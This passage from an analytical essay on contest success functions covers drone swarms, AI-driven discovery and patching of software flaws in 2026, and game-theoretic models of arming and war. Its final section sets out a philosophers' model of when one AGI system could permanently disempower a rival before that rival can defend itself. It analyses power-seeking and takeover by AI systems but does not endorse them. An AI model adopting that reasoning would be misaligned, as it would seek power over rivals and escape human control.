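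That would stop the attack only if each drone could beat everything that came through its patch. A drone that destroys targets by ramming them can stop only one attacker, so if 50 fly at the same spot, the defending side has to fill the gap before the other 49 arrive. Successive waves in a ground invasion create the same problem, but the defender has much more time to respond. Garfinkel and Dafoe call OD-scaling for swarms plausible but far from certain. They also limit the argument to cases where other drones are the main defense, and guns or weapons that cover a whole area could change the result.

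When they wrote, armed swarms were speculative. Interception records from drone warfare could test the idea if they covered attacks of different sizes. If both sides used ten times as many drones and the same share got through, drones would be behaving like missiles. If the share fell toward zero, defenders would be saturating the airspace. A high interception rate in attacks of one size is consistent with both explanations.

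### When the formula settles the answer in advance

Neither of the two standard formulas can produce OD-scaling. The ratio form rules out any scaling effect, because it gives the same chance at every scale as long as the ratio of forces stays fixed. For the difference form, let the attacker's force be c times the defender's, so that A = cD, and let D grow. The formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − 1)D))

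If the forces are equal, c is 1 and the attacker's chance of winning stays at 0.5 as both sides grow. If the attacker's force is larger, its chance rises toward 1, and if it is smaller, its chance falls toward 0.

Giving the defender an advantage can create a scaling effect, but the direction of the effect depends on how the modeler represents that advantage. The table gives the attacker's chance of winning when the forces are equal.

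| Formula | 1 against 1 | 5 against 5 | 10 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio form, any m | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Difference form, any k | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ratio form, m = 1, defender has a head start of 5 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Difference form, k = 0.1, each defender counts as two | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

If a model gives the defender a head start, growth on both sides favors the attacker, because the defender's fixed advantage matters less in a larger war. Growth favors the defender if the model instead counts each defender double, because the gap in effective strength widens. Both are reasonable ways to represent a strong defensive position, so a modeler who wants to know whether cheaper weapons will help attackers can decide the answer by choosing a formula, perhaps without noticing. The invasion and software models are less open to this problem, because their scaling comes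 from testable assumptions about space, crowding and discovery.

### Holes that defenders can only watch

Finding a weak point helps a defender most if the defender can fix it permanently. A programmer who repairs a flaw doesn't have to guard it afterwards. But a hospital may know that an old scanner has a security flaw and have no way to update it. Similarly, no company can eliminate its employees' tendency to trust a convincing email. In such cases the defender has to keep spending some of its limited attention on guarding the weak point.

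Suppose that in the ten-flaw model the defender can't repair flaws and can watch only three of those it knows about, and the attacker doesn't know which three. If each side finds five flaws, the attacker has on average 3.5 unwatched flaws to use, compared with 2.5 unrepaired ones under instant repair. If each side finds all ten, the attacker has seven instead of none. Giving both sides better tools for finding flaws now helps the attacker at every level of effort, because the defender learns of more flaws but can still watch only three.

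Most software falls between these cases. A developer can usually write a repair, called a patch, but writing, testing and installing it take time, and until then users cannot fix the flaw.

### When both sides adapt

These comparisons keep the ratio of effort between the sides fixed, but a defender facing a new threat would probably spend more. In *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, Tabarrok (2024) gives the example of $10,000 of drones that can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. He argues that navies wouldn't lose all their carriers, because they would buy any defense that stopped the drones and cost less than the ship. The more valuable the things a weapon threatens, the more their owners can afford to spend on defending them, so he expects shifts in the balance to be "attenuated and somewhat self balancing".

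The software model gives him some support, because as both sides add effort, the defender gains more from each extra unit and the attacker gains less. With ten flaws, an extra unit of defensive effort removes 0.1 expected zero days when the attacker's effort is 1, and 0.5 when it is 5. An extra unit of the attacker's effort adds 0.9 expected zero days when the defender's effort is 1, and 0.5 when it is 5.

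The argument works less well where defense is expensive. If a navy spends $9 billion to protect a $10 billion carrier, it keeps the ship, but the defense costs almost as much as losing the ship would have. In the missile model, a navy also has to increase its interceptors much faster than the enemy increases its missiles.

Adaptation also takes time. A reader of Tabarrok's essay objects in a comment that adversaries stay in balance only when the advantage shifts slowly compared with how fast they adapt. The reader's example is a small group that uses an AI system's instructions to make a biological weapon, which might leave humanity no chance to respond. I think this seriously limits Tabarrok's argument, because the money a defender is willing to spend after an attack may come too late. One can partly measure how quickly defenders adapt by looking at software, where AI systems suddenly became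 much better at finding flaws in 2026.

### How many flaws AI systems found in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

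Anthropic also used the model to check more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws by May and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 37,966 by November.

These totals exaggerate the number of dangerous flaws. Independent firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were high or critical. By November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had analyzed 34 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

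Firefox is the clearest case of rapid discovery. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an earlier Anthropic model led to 22 security fixes in one version of the browser, and that Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes two versions later. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as calling the defects "finite" and saying that defenders can "finally find them all", which matches the saturation condition.

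The jump from 22 to 271 doesn't show that they are close to doing so. The earlier search missed most of the flaws, and a still better model might reveal that Mythos Preview did too. Evidence of saturation would be a series of searches, each at least as thorough as the last, that found fewer and fewer flaws.

### How fast defenders patched them

Maintainers of open-source software repaired flaws much more slowly than AI systems found them. By May, they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many reports were recent, and a patch took two weeks on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports that the security company Tuskira counted about 25 verified flaws and about 1.5 credited repairs a day over nine weeks.

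Later figures are hard to reconcile. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 reported flaws as fixed, about 4 percent, and didn't mark the other 4,866 as fixed. Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave 629 confirmed patches out of 5,087 flaws, or 12 percent. Record-keeping explains at least part of the difference. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had already found in September that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its ledger listed 202. Maintainers had never received most of the 37,966 total findings and couldn't have fixed them, but critics often use that total to calculate a fix rate of less than 1 percent.

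Organizations did far better at fixing flaws in code they controlled. Mozilla fixed its 271 flaws in a single release. Companies using an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was largely because they were fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Anthropic also claims more than 18,000 fixes to its internal systems. These figures are mostly self-reported, but the difference is large, and control over the code is an obvious cause.

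The software model can include slow repair. Let q be the share of the flaws the defender finds that it has also patched. For efforts no greater than N, the number of flaws the attacker can use becomes

E[S] = A · (1 − qD/N)

With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

| Effort by each side | All found flaws patched | Half patched | 12 percent patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
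| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 8.8 |

The attacker's success peaks at an effort of N/(2q). If the defender patches half the flaws it finds or fewer, more searching by both sides helps the attacker until both have found every flaw. Local defense superiority fails in this case because the attacker can still use a flaw that the defender has found but not repaired. On this reasoning, an organization like Mozilla could benefit from more searching on both sides, while the users of a slowly patched open-source project would be worse off for now. Schneier (2026) makes the same point informally in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, where he says he thinks the technology favors defenders if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

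A low q partly reflects a backlog that maintainers may eventually clear. But even a finished patch is slow to reach users. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between a private report and an installed fix at a typical company. Companies usually spend two to six weeks testing a patch for ordinary software, because a repair can break other things. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes November outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, among others, that may have come from hurried patching.

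### What attackers did with the flaws

Attackers have used few of the security flaws that AI systems are known to have found. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 such flaws from the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

This is reassuring about the flaws on the list, but it can't show whether attackers have gained zero days. The list contains only reported flaws, whereas the model's output is the number of flaws that attackers have found and defenders haven't. Google has confirmed one case in which attackers used an AI model to find and exploit a zero day, which Resilient Cyber's *Newsletter 97* calls the first documented example. Other cases may have gone undetected.

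Attackers are also getting faster. According to VulnCheck, the median time from a flaw's public disclosure to its first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. About 23 percent of the exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day of disclosure. One reason may be that AI systems can work out an attack from small public clues, such as a change to a program's code. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that this weakens the usual practice of keeping a flaw quiet until a patch is ready. Once published, the patch can also help attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it. The model leaves this out because it assumes a single moment of discovery.

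### Whether different tools find the same flaws

There is good evidence that AI tools often find the same flaws. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, said that the private mailing list for security flaws in its core had become "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026), he attributed this to different researchers using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 of 2,736 in September to 1,654 of 7,349 in November, though some might repeat Anthropic's own reports rather than someone else's.

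In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap helps defenders if attackers' tools find the same flaws. But Torvalds's complaint concerns people who report what they find. Attackers might use different models or search programs that few researchers examine.

Overlap also helps defenders only if someone fixes the flaws that both sides find. If an attacker and a defender find the same flaw on the same day and the fix takes three months to reach users, the attacker has three months to exploit it. Duplicate reports lengthen the delay because volunteers have to read them all. Monthly reports and enquiries to the security inbox of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine to about 70.

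### How fast new code adds flaws

The defender's eventual advantage depends on flaws running out. Suppose a program has ten flaws and its developers add two a month. If they also remove two a month, it will always have ten, but if they remove three a month, it will have none after ten months. Finding flaws faster doesn't by itself determine whether developers remove more than they add.

Public counts can't settle this, because they record when someone reported a flaw and not when a programmer created it. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) covered a forecast of about 66,000 newly published flaws for the year. Hendrix and Faler report that the total passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double that of 2025. Part of the rise comes from organizations adding old records to the catalog. The rest could mean that defenders are clearing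 out old mistakes, that there is more faulty software, or both.

AI prevents some new software flaws and introduces others. Developers can use it to catch mistakes before they release a program, and Anthropic expects this to make software much safer eventually. But people also use AI assistants to write small, temporary applications, which often contain flaws that are never listed in a public catalog. To measure the net effect, researchers could take programs of similar size from successive years, search them all with the same tool, and compare the number of flaws in their newest code.

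## How does the function shape decisions to arm and to fight?

The calculations so far mostly take each side's effort as given. But governments choose how much to arm, and the contest success function affects that choice because it determines how much an extra soldier or tank improves their chances of winning. It also affects whether they would do better to fight or to make a deal.

### What two equal sides spend

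Suppose two equal sides contest a prize worth V. The winner takes all of it, and neither side recovers what it spent. Under the ratio form, a side that spends A against a rival spending D expects to gain

V · A^m / (A^m + D^m) − A

Spending more pays as long as each extra unit adds more than one unit to expected winnings. The best amount is therefore the one where

V · m · A^(m−1) · D^m / (A^m + D^m)² = 1

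Equal sides face the same problem, so A = D. The left side then simplifies to mV/(4A), which gives

A = D = mV/4

With a prize of 100 and m = 1, each side spends 25. Each has an even chance of winning, so it expects winnings of 50 and a net gain of 25. Neither side can increase its net gain by changing only its own spending. If its rival spends 25, a side that spends 10 expects a net gain of about 19, and one that spends 40 expects about 22.

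Both sides would be better off spending nothing and taking 50 each. But if one side had no arms, the other could seize the whole prize with a tiny force, so disarmament lasts only if something enforces it.

Spending rises with m because a more decisive contest rewards a small lead more. At m = 0.5 each side spends 12.5, and at m = 2 each spends 50, which is as much as it expects to win.

### What happens above m = 2

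At m = 3 the formula has each side spending 75. Each would win back only 50 on average, a loss of 25, so it would do better to spend nothing. But if one side spent nothing, the other would cut its own spending to almost zero, and the first would then want to arm. No pair of fixed amounts is stable, so the solution mV/4 fails for any m above 2.

As m grows without bound, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the bigger spender always wins. A rival who knew a side's spending could beat it by spending slightly more, so in equilibrium each side picks its spending at random, with every amount from 0 to 100 equally likely. Against such a rival, a side that spends 30 wins the prize of 100 with probability 0.3, so its expected winnings are 30, equal to its spending. Any other amount up to 100 also breaks even on average, so neither side can gain by changing its plan.

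On average each side spends 50, so together they spend 100, the full value of the prize. The total is the same at m = 2, but the amounts now vary widely. If one side spends 80 and the other 90, their total of 170 exceeds the value of the prize by 70.

### Producing or arming

A country that moves workers from farms to arms factories also has less food for anyone to fight over. Garfinkel and Skaperdas include this effect in a second model. Each side has R units of a resource, such as labor, and divides it between goods and arms. Both sides' goods go into a common pool, and the winner takes the pool. If the sides make G₁ and G₂ units of arms, the first side expects

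P · (2R − G₁ − G₂)

where P is its chance of winning under the ratio form. When the sides are equal, each makes mR/(m + 1) units of arms. With R = 100 and m = 1, that is 50 each. The pool shrinks from 200 to 100, and each side expects 50 units of goods instead of the 100 it would have if neither armed.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that m is at most 1, but this solution also holds for larger values. A side that makes no arms ends up with no goods, not even its own, so neither side can do better by making none. At m = 3, each side puts 75 of its 100 units into arms and expects 25 units of goods.

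A richer side doesn't necessarily have better odds in this model. If one side has 120 units and the other has 80, each still makes 50 units of arms at m = 1, and they have equal chances. The richer side contributes 70 units of goods to the pool and the poorer side 30. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side puts a larger share of its resources into arms because it gains relatively more from seizing goods than from producing them. But at m = 1, a side with less than a third of its rival's resources can't match its rival's arms, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that wealth also helps if the sides dislike risk.

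The more productive side can expect to end up with less than its rival. Suppose both sides have 100 units, but one can turn each unit into four units of goods and the other into only one. The productive side gives up four units of goods for every gun it makes, while its rival gives up one, so the productive side makes about 42 guns and its rival about 83. The productive side contributes 233 of the 250 units of goods they fight over but wins with probability 1/3, so it expects about 83 units and its rival about 167. If each could keep what it produced, they would have 400 and 100. Garfinkel and Skaperdas see the same pattern in the long periods of history when kings, lords and knights lived better than the people who produced their food.

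### Why armed rivals settle

Once both sides have armed, they usually have good reason not to fight. War destroys goods they could have divided. It can also leave each side with a poor mix of resources, as when the winner takes land but the people living there flee to what remains of the loser's territory. A dislike of risk is another reason to avoid war.

Settling saves what war would have destroyed, but the sides still arm, because a side with more guns can demand a better deal. How much they arm depends on how they expect to divide the goods. The table uses Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formulas with R = 100 and m = 1, and assumes that war destroys 40 percent of the goods.

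| Outcome | Arms made by each side | Goods each side expects |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 30 |
| Settlement, with shares equal to the chances of winning | 50 | 50 |
| Settlement, with an equal split of what peace saves | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| No arms and an equal division | 0 | 100 |

In the third row, each side gets what it would expect from a war plus half of the goods that the war would have destroyed. An extra gun improves a side's claim only to the 60 percent of the goods that would survive a war, so guns are worth less and both sides make fewer of them. They arm less when war would be more destructive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that norms against bargaining with threats could make both sides better off, even if the final division stayed the same.

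### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the best-known account of why rivals should be able to settle without fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would do damage worth 0.1 to each state. A therefore expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any peaceful division that gives A more than 0.5 and B more than 0.3 is better for both than war, so A's share can be anything between 0.5 and 0.7.

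The costs of war determine how wide this range is, and the contest success function determines where it lies. The lottery rule (m = 1) gives an army of 300 a 0.6 chance of winning against one of 200. Under the ratio form with m = 2, A's chance would be about 0.69 and the range would run from 0.59 to 0.79. If the territory is currently divided equally, A has no reason to fight at m = 1. At m = 2 it would rather fight than accept the division, even though its army hasn't grown and B has done nothing to provoke it.

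A range of this kind exists whenever war is costly and both sides agree on the odds, so Fearon needed to explain why wars still happen. One reason is that states know things about their own strength that their rivals don't. Suppose A would beat a weak B with probability 0.6 and a strong B with probability 0.4, but can't tell which it faces. A makes one final demand. If it demands half the territory, B accepts either way. If it demands 0.7, a weak B accepts, but a strong B fights, and A then expects only 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The larger demand is better for A on average if it thinks B is more likely to be weak than strong. If B is strong, the two fight a war that both would have avoided had A known B's strength.

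B could tell A that it is strong, but a weak B would make the same claim to get better terms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe work in which a strong B proves its strength by going to war, because a weak B would lose too much by fighting to imitate it.

The other main reason is that states can't bind themselves to future behavior. Suppose that striking first raises the attacker's chance of winning by 0.15, so that A would win with probability 0.75 if A struck first, and B with probability 0.55 if B struck first. After subtracting 0.1 for each side's losses from war, A would accept no less than 0.65 of the territory and B no less than 0.45. These add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both, even though each knows exactly how strong the other is. They could still settle if each could reliably promise not to attack.

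A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year for three years, and a war in the first year settles who owns it for all three. A's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will fall to 0.2 next year. Fighting now is worth 3 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.7 to A. To keep the peace, B can offer A at most the whole first year's yield. From the second year on, B could expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 from war, so it would leave A no more than 0.5 for the last two years. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.5 to A, and A attacks. War now leaves B with only 1.1, so B would rather promise A 1.8 over the three years, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it had grown stronger.

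Fearon also considered prizes that the sides can't divide, such as a throne, but he thought states could usually still reach a deal by paying compensation or trading concessions on other issues.

### Why a longer future can lead to war

Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that caring about the future can lead states to fight when a war would remove a rival for good. People often expect such states to cooperate instead, because each can punish the other later for breaking an agreement.

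In their model, two equal sides contest a prize in each of two periods. In the first period they either settle or fight. If they settle, they have to arm again in the second period. If they fight, the loser disappears, and the winner takes the whole prize in both periods without needing any more arms, though the damage from the war also reduces the second prize. Let φ be the share of the prize that survives a war, and λ the value that the sides place on the second period compared with the first. Both sides prefer war when

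φ > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2)

Suppose that the prize is 100 in each period, m is 1 and war destroys 15 percent. If the sides settle, each gets 50 in the first period. In the second, each gets another 50 but spends 21.25 on arms, which leaves 28.75. If they fight, each has an even chance of 85 in both periods. The table leaves out the arms that each side bought before deciding whether to settle or fight.

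| | Second period counts half | Second period counts fully |
|---|---|---|
| Settle | 64.4 | 78.8 |
| Fight | 63.8 | 85.0 |

The sides fight rather than settle when they care enough about the future. War causes losses in both periods, but it also removes the need to arm in the second, which matters more to a side that cares more about the future. A higher m also makes war more attractive, because staying armed in peacetime then takes more resources.

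Both sides would do best under an enforceable treaty to disarm in the second period, but such a treaty isn't possible in the model. With one, each side would get 100 in total if it valued the second period as much as the first.

It also assumes that the loser never comes back. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say that a milder assumption would work, as long as defeat left the loser weak enough. Leaving out third states seems a more serious limitation, because a winner with other rivals would still need an army and might face them weakened by the war.

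### Fearon's war constraint

In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that interact repeatedly, with no fixed last period. In each period, they choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help a state deter an attack or take territory, and give it more influence over other disputed issues, such as trade or borders. The states can save money by agreeing to compete less over these issues, but if they disarm too far, one of them will be tempted to invade. Fearon calls this limit on cooperation the war constraint.

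Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, build on his model and write the constraint as

(1 − a + γ/2) / (1 − δ) ≥ max over x of { 1 − x + P(x, a) · [γ − c + δ(1 + μ)] / (1 − δ) }

The left side is the value of permanent peace, and the right side is the value of the best possible attack. Each state has resources of 1 per year and spends a on arms in peacetime. The disputed issues are worth γ per year, and equally armed states split them evenly. An attacker arms to level x and wins with probability P(x, a), where P is the contest success function. The winner gets all the disputed issues, keeps its own resources without having to arm again, and gets a yearly benefit of μ from ruling its rival. It also pays a yearly cost of c for the war. Each year counts δ times as much as the year before.

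When δ is close to 1, states care about the distant future almost as much as the present. An attacker then spends everything it has on arms, because one year's sacrifice is tiny compared with a permanent victory. Suppose each state has 100 a year, the issues are worth 80, ruling the rival is worth 20 and the war costs 50. Victory is worth 100 + 80 + 20 − 50 = 150 a year. Suppose also that the attacker's chance of winning follows the lottery rule, with each unit of the defender's arms counting as 1.25 units.

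| Arms held by each state in peace | Yearly value of peace | Yearly value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130 | 133 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 30 | 110 | 109 |
| 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 90 | 92 |

Peace holds only when each state's arms are between 20 and 40. At 10, each state is too weakly defended to deter an attack. At 50, each is well defended, but peace requires so much spending on arms that risking a war to end that spending is worthwhile. Fearon describes a feedback loop in which arming to deter a rival makes the status quo worth less to a state, which gives it more reason to attack, so its rival needs more arms to deter it.

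Suppose the states also compete for influence over the disputed issues, and their shares follow the ratio form with m = 1.5. Without an agreement, each would spend mV/4, or 30 a year. Both would gain by agreeing to spend only 20, but the war constraint keeps them from going lower, because an agreement to spend less than 20 would invite an attack.

In Fearon's model, states waste money on arms even though they are certain of each other's aims. Knowing that the other would invade if it expected to gain is enough to make each of them arm. In standard accounts of the security dilemma, by contrast, a state's efforts to protect itself frighten a rival that can't tell whether the state wants territory.

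The contest success function largely determines how much the two sides waste. If each unit of the defender's arms counted as 2, about 6 units of arms would keep the peace. At 1.5 it would take about 11 units, and at 1.25 it would take 20. At 1.2, no amount of arms could prevent war.

### Is offensive advantage always worse?

The example fits an older view, associated with a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, that technology favoring attackers makes the world more dangerous. States must spend more to be safe, have more reason to strike first, and are more likely to mistake a rival's precautions for preparations to invade.

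Bressler and colleagues agree that this is true as long as peace lasts. But they argue that once offense is strong enough to make war unavoidable, a further advantage to attackers can make states better off, because wars become smaller and shorter. A graph of the states' combined welfare against offensive advantage is therefore U-shaped. Strong defense gives the best outcome, strong offense the second best, and a balance near the middle the worst.

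They argue that wars become smaller because arms matter most when neither attack nor defense has the advantage. The ratio form with a weight w on the defender's force shows why. At m = 1, an attacker and a defender who contest a prize V each spend

V · w / (1 + w)²

For a prize of 100, this is 25 when w is 1, and it falls as w moves away from 1 in either direction. If position or surprise has largely decided the contest, an extra tank is less likely to change the result.

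Bressler and colleagues explain why wars become shorter by dividing a war into operations, each of which either ends the war or leads to a stalemate and another operation. They assume the chance of stalemate is 1/(r + 1), where r is the number of defending units that one attacking unit is worth, or 1/w in the terms used above.

| Defending units that one attacking unit is worth (r) | Arms bought by each side for a prize of 100 | Chance that an operation ends in stalemate | Average number of operations |
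|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 19 | 75% | 4 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 1.1 |

As r rises above 1, the sides arm less and wars become shorter, and both changes reduce the resources used in war. The reduction in arms follows from the ratio form, but the shorter wars come from an assumption about stalemates. That assumption is plausible, and many earlier writers made it informally, but the model isn't evidence for it.

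Their historical examples include Napoleon's campaigns. He invaded Austria in 1805 with about 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. The next year he invaded Prussia with 160,000 men and took Berlin in 19 days. Central Europe's farms could feed a fast-moving army, which favored the attacker. Russia was poorer and much larger, so in 1812 he spent months assembling supplies and 685,000 men, most of whom he lost. The contrast fits the model, although by 1812 Napoleon also controlled more of Europe and could raise a larger army for any purpose.

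They also argue that better siege weapons and larger standing armies helped end long periods of war between rival states in Japan and ancient China. In Japan, unification led to more than two centuries of peace under the Tokugawa shoguns. But Japan is also evidence against the assumption that a winner can stop arming. Toyotomi Hideyoshi had unified the country by 1590 and was left with a huge, idle army. In 1592 he used it to invade Korea, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

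The welfare result depends heavily on what the model counts. The losing state gets zero forever, and its people then count only for what they are worth to the conqueror. The model also leaves out the loss of personal freedom and the danger of a bad government that nobody can remove. Bressler and colleagues acknowledge these omissions and say that a voluntary union would be better than conquest. They also warn that leaders often overestimate offense. Germany in 1941, North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1980 all expected quick victories but ended up in long wars.

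Their result applies only if a certain victory would bring more than it costs. Otherwise nobody attacks, whatever the balance between offense and defense. In the example with a victory worth 150 a year, attacks cease once the cost of war rises from 50 to more than 60. Bressler and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons may have put many states in this position, though their model leaves out accidental war.

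### Risk as a reason for peace

Bressler and colleagues accept that stronger offense makes war more likely. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, doubts this. He compares Europe from 1648 to 1789 with Europe from 1815 to 1914. Wars in the earlier period were frequent and on average bloodier, and they tended to last years without a decisive battle, which suggests that defense was strong. Wars in the later period were typically short and decisive, which suggests that offense was strong, but there were fewer of them.

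His explanation is that offensive advantage raises the stakes of war. A king can fight over a border province with little danger to his throne when defense is strong, but when offense is strong, the same war may end with an enemy army in his capital. Even a ruler who wants more territory may therefore decide not to fight.

Suppose a ruler has 100 units of territory and values any amount by its square root, so each extra unit matters less to him than the one before. With strong defense, a war gives him an even chance of gaining or losing 10 units. He values this gamble the same as 99.75 units for certain, so the risk hardly bothers him. With strong offense, a war gives him an even chance of doubling his territory or losing it all. He values that gamble the same as 50 units for certain, so he would give up almost half his territory to avoid the war. The average outcome is 100 units in both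 cases. Bressler and colleagues' model and the two-period model of Garfinkel and Skaperdas can't show this effect, because the states in them care only about average outcomes.

Fearon points to two facts that support the older view. Nuclear weapons, which he thinks favor defense when states can protect them from a first strike, have coincided with peace between the major powers. Distance makes attacking harder, and states that share a border have fought each other much more often than states that are farther apart. He calls the overall support for the older view mixed.

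Van Evera found that the history of war in Europe since 1815 clearly supported the hypothesis that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Fearon objects that Van Evera counted diplomacy as part of the offense-defense balance, including whether Britain was willing to help states under attack. With diplomacy included, the hypothesis comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to prevent it.

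Fearon's own measure also has a weakness, because he judges the strength of offense partly by how long wars lasted. If nineteenth-century rulers had become more cautious for some other reason, they might have fought only the wars they expected to win quickly. Wars would then have been rarer and shorter even if attacking had become no easier. Fearon limits this problem by looking at wars between roughly equal opponents, but states with equal armies can still differ in leadership or planning, and a cautious ruler would wait for such an advantage before attacking.

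## How has a success rule been written for a conflict between AI systems?

The states in these models coexist and can arm at the same time. AI systems might instead be created months apart, which would let one attack before its rival could defend itself. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein wrote a contest success function for this situation. Their Lag-Attack-Defense model predicts whether only one system will survive (a unipolar outcome) or several will (a multipolar outcome).

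The two philosophers posted the paper as a draft for comment, and it seems to have remained one. They define an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with general abilities that makes plans, understands how power would help it reach its goals, and seeks that power. They also assume that an AGI will improve itself if it can, so any survivor would eventually become superintelligent.

### Four times and a rule

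In the model, a system's takeoff begins when it comes into existence. Takeoff ends when the system is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defense. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defense. The leader is the system that starts takeoff first, and the follower is the one that starts later.

| Time | What it measures | Example |
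|---|---|---|
| Takeoff time (TT) | How long each system's takeoff lasts | 30 days |
| Lag time (LT) | How long after the leader the follower starts takeoff | 60 days |
| Attack time (AT) | How long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack | 6 days |
| Defense time (DT) | How long a system needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defense | 3 days |

With these values, the leader attacks on day 36, after 30 days of takeoff and 6 of preparation. The follower can't complete its defense until day 93, so the leader disables it.

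In general, the outcome is unipolar if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

and subtracting TT from both sides gives

AT < LT + DT

Takeoff time cancels out because it delays both systems equally. If takeoff lasted 300 days instead of 30, the attack would come on day 306 and the defense on day 363, which is still 57 days too late.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the shape of takeoff matters. In his example, an AI project takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover point. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive advantage. This gap in capability makes no difference in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, because a completed defense stops any attack, however capable the attacker is.

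Takeoff time cancels out only if both systems take equally long. If the follower's developers added safety measures that lengthened its takeoff by 20 days, the effect would be the same as 20 more days of lag. The model also assumes that nobody else acts during takeoff. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, IAPS writes that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice an American lead and react. A slow takeoff could therefore change the outcome if governments can intervene before the leader is ready to attack.

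The rule favors the leader. If attack and defense take equally long, the leader wins with any lead. A follower that starts two days behind must complete its defense in less than four days to survive an attack that takes six.

### Times instead of troops

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein place their rule among contest success functions by writing it as

f(AT, LT, DT) = 1 if AT < LT + DT, and 0 otherwise

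where 1 means the attack succeeds. The inputs are three lengths of time instead of numbers of troops, and the output is success or failure. Computing power, money and intelligence matter only because they make attack or defense faster or slower. The authors see lag time as the distinctive part of their model, because a decision to use military force usually depends on each side's strength at a single moment.

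More resources for both systems tend to help the leader, because they shorten attack and defense times but leave the lag unchanged. The draft gives an example in which scarcity helps the follower. If attack time (AT) is 100, defense time (DT) is 50 and the lag (LT) is 51, the leader wins narrowly, because AT is just below LT + DT, which is 101. If scarce resources make attack and defense take 50 percent longer, AT becomes 150 and LT + DT becomes 126, so the follower survives. The draft therefore suggests limiting AI systems' access to resources.

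The numbers in this example may make the policy look more powerful than it is. Any slowdown of more than 2 percent would have saved the follower here, but in the example with a 60-day lag, attack and defense would both have to take more than 20 times as long. If defense takes longer than attack to begin with, slowing both by the same proportion never helps.

### Six orderings and a lower bound

Nobody knows how long the lag, the attack or the defense would take, but knowing which takes longer can be enough to determine the outcome. If defense takes longer than attack, the leader wins however long the lag is. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader strikes before the follower finishes takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give probabilities for a person who expects the lag to last months, attack and defense to take days, and defense to take about half as long as attack.

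| Order, longest time first | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
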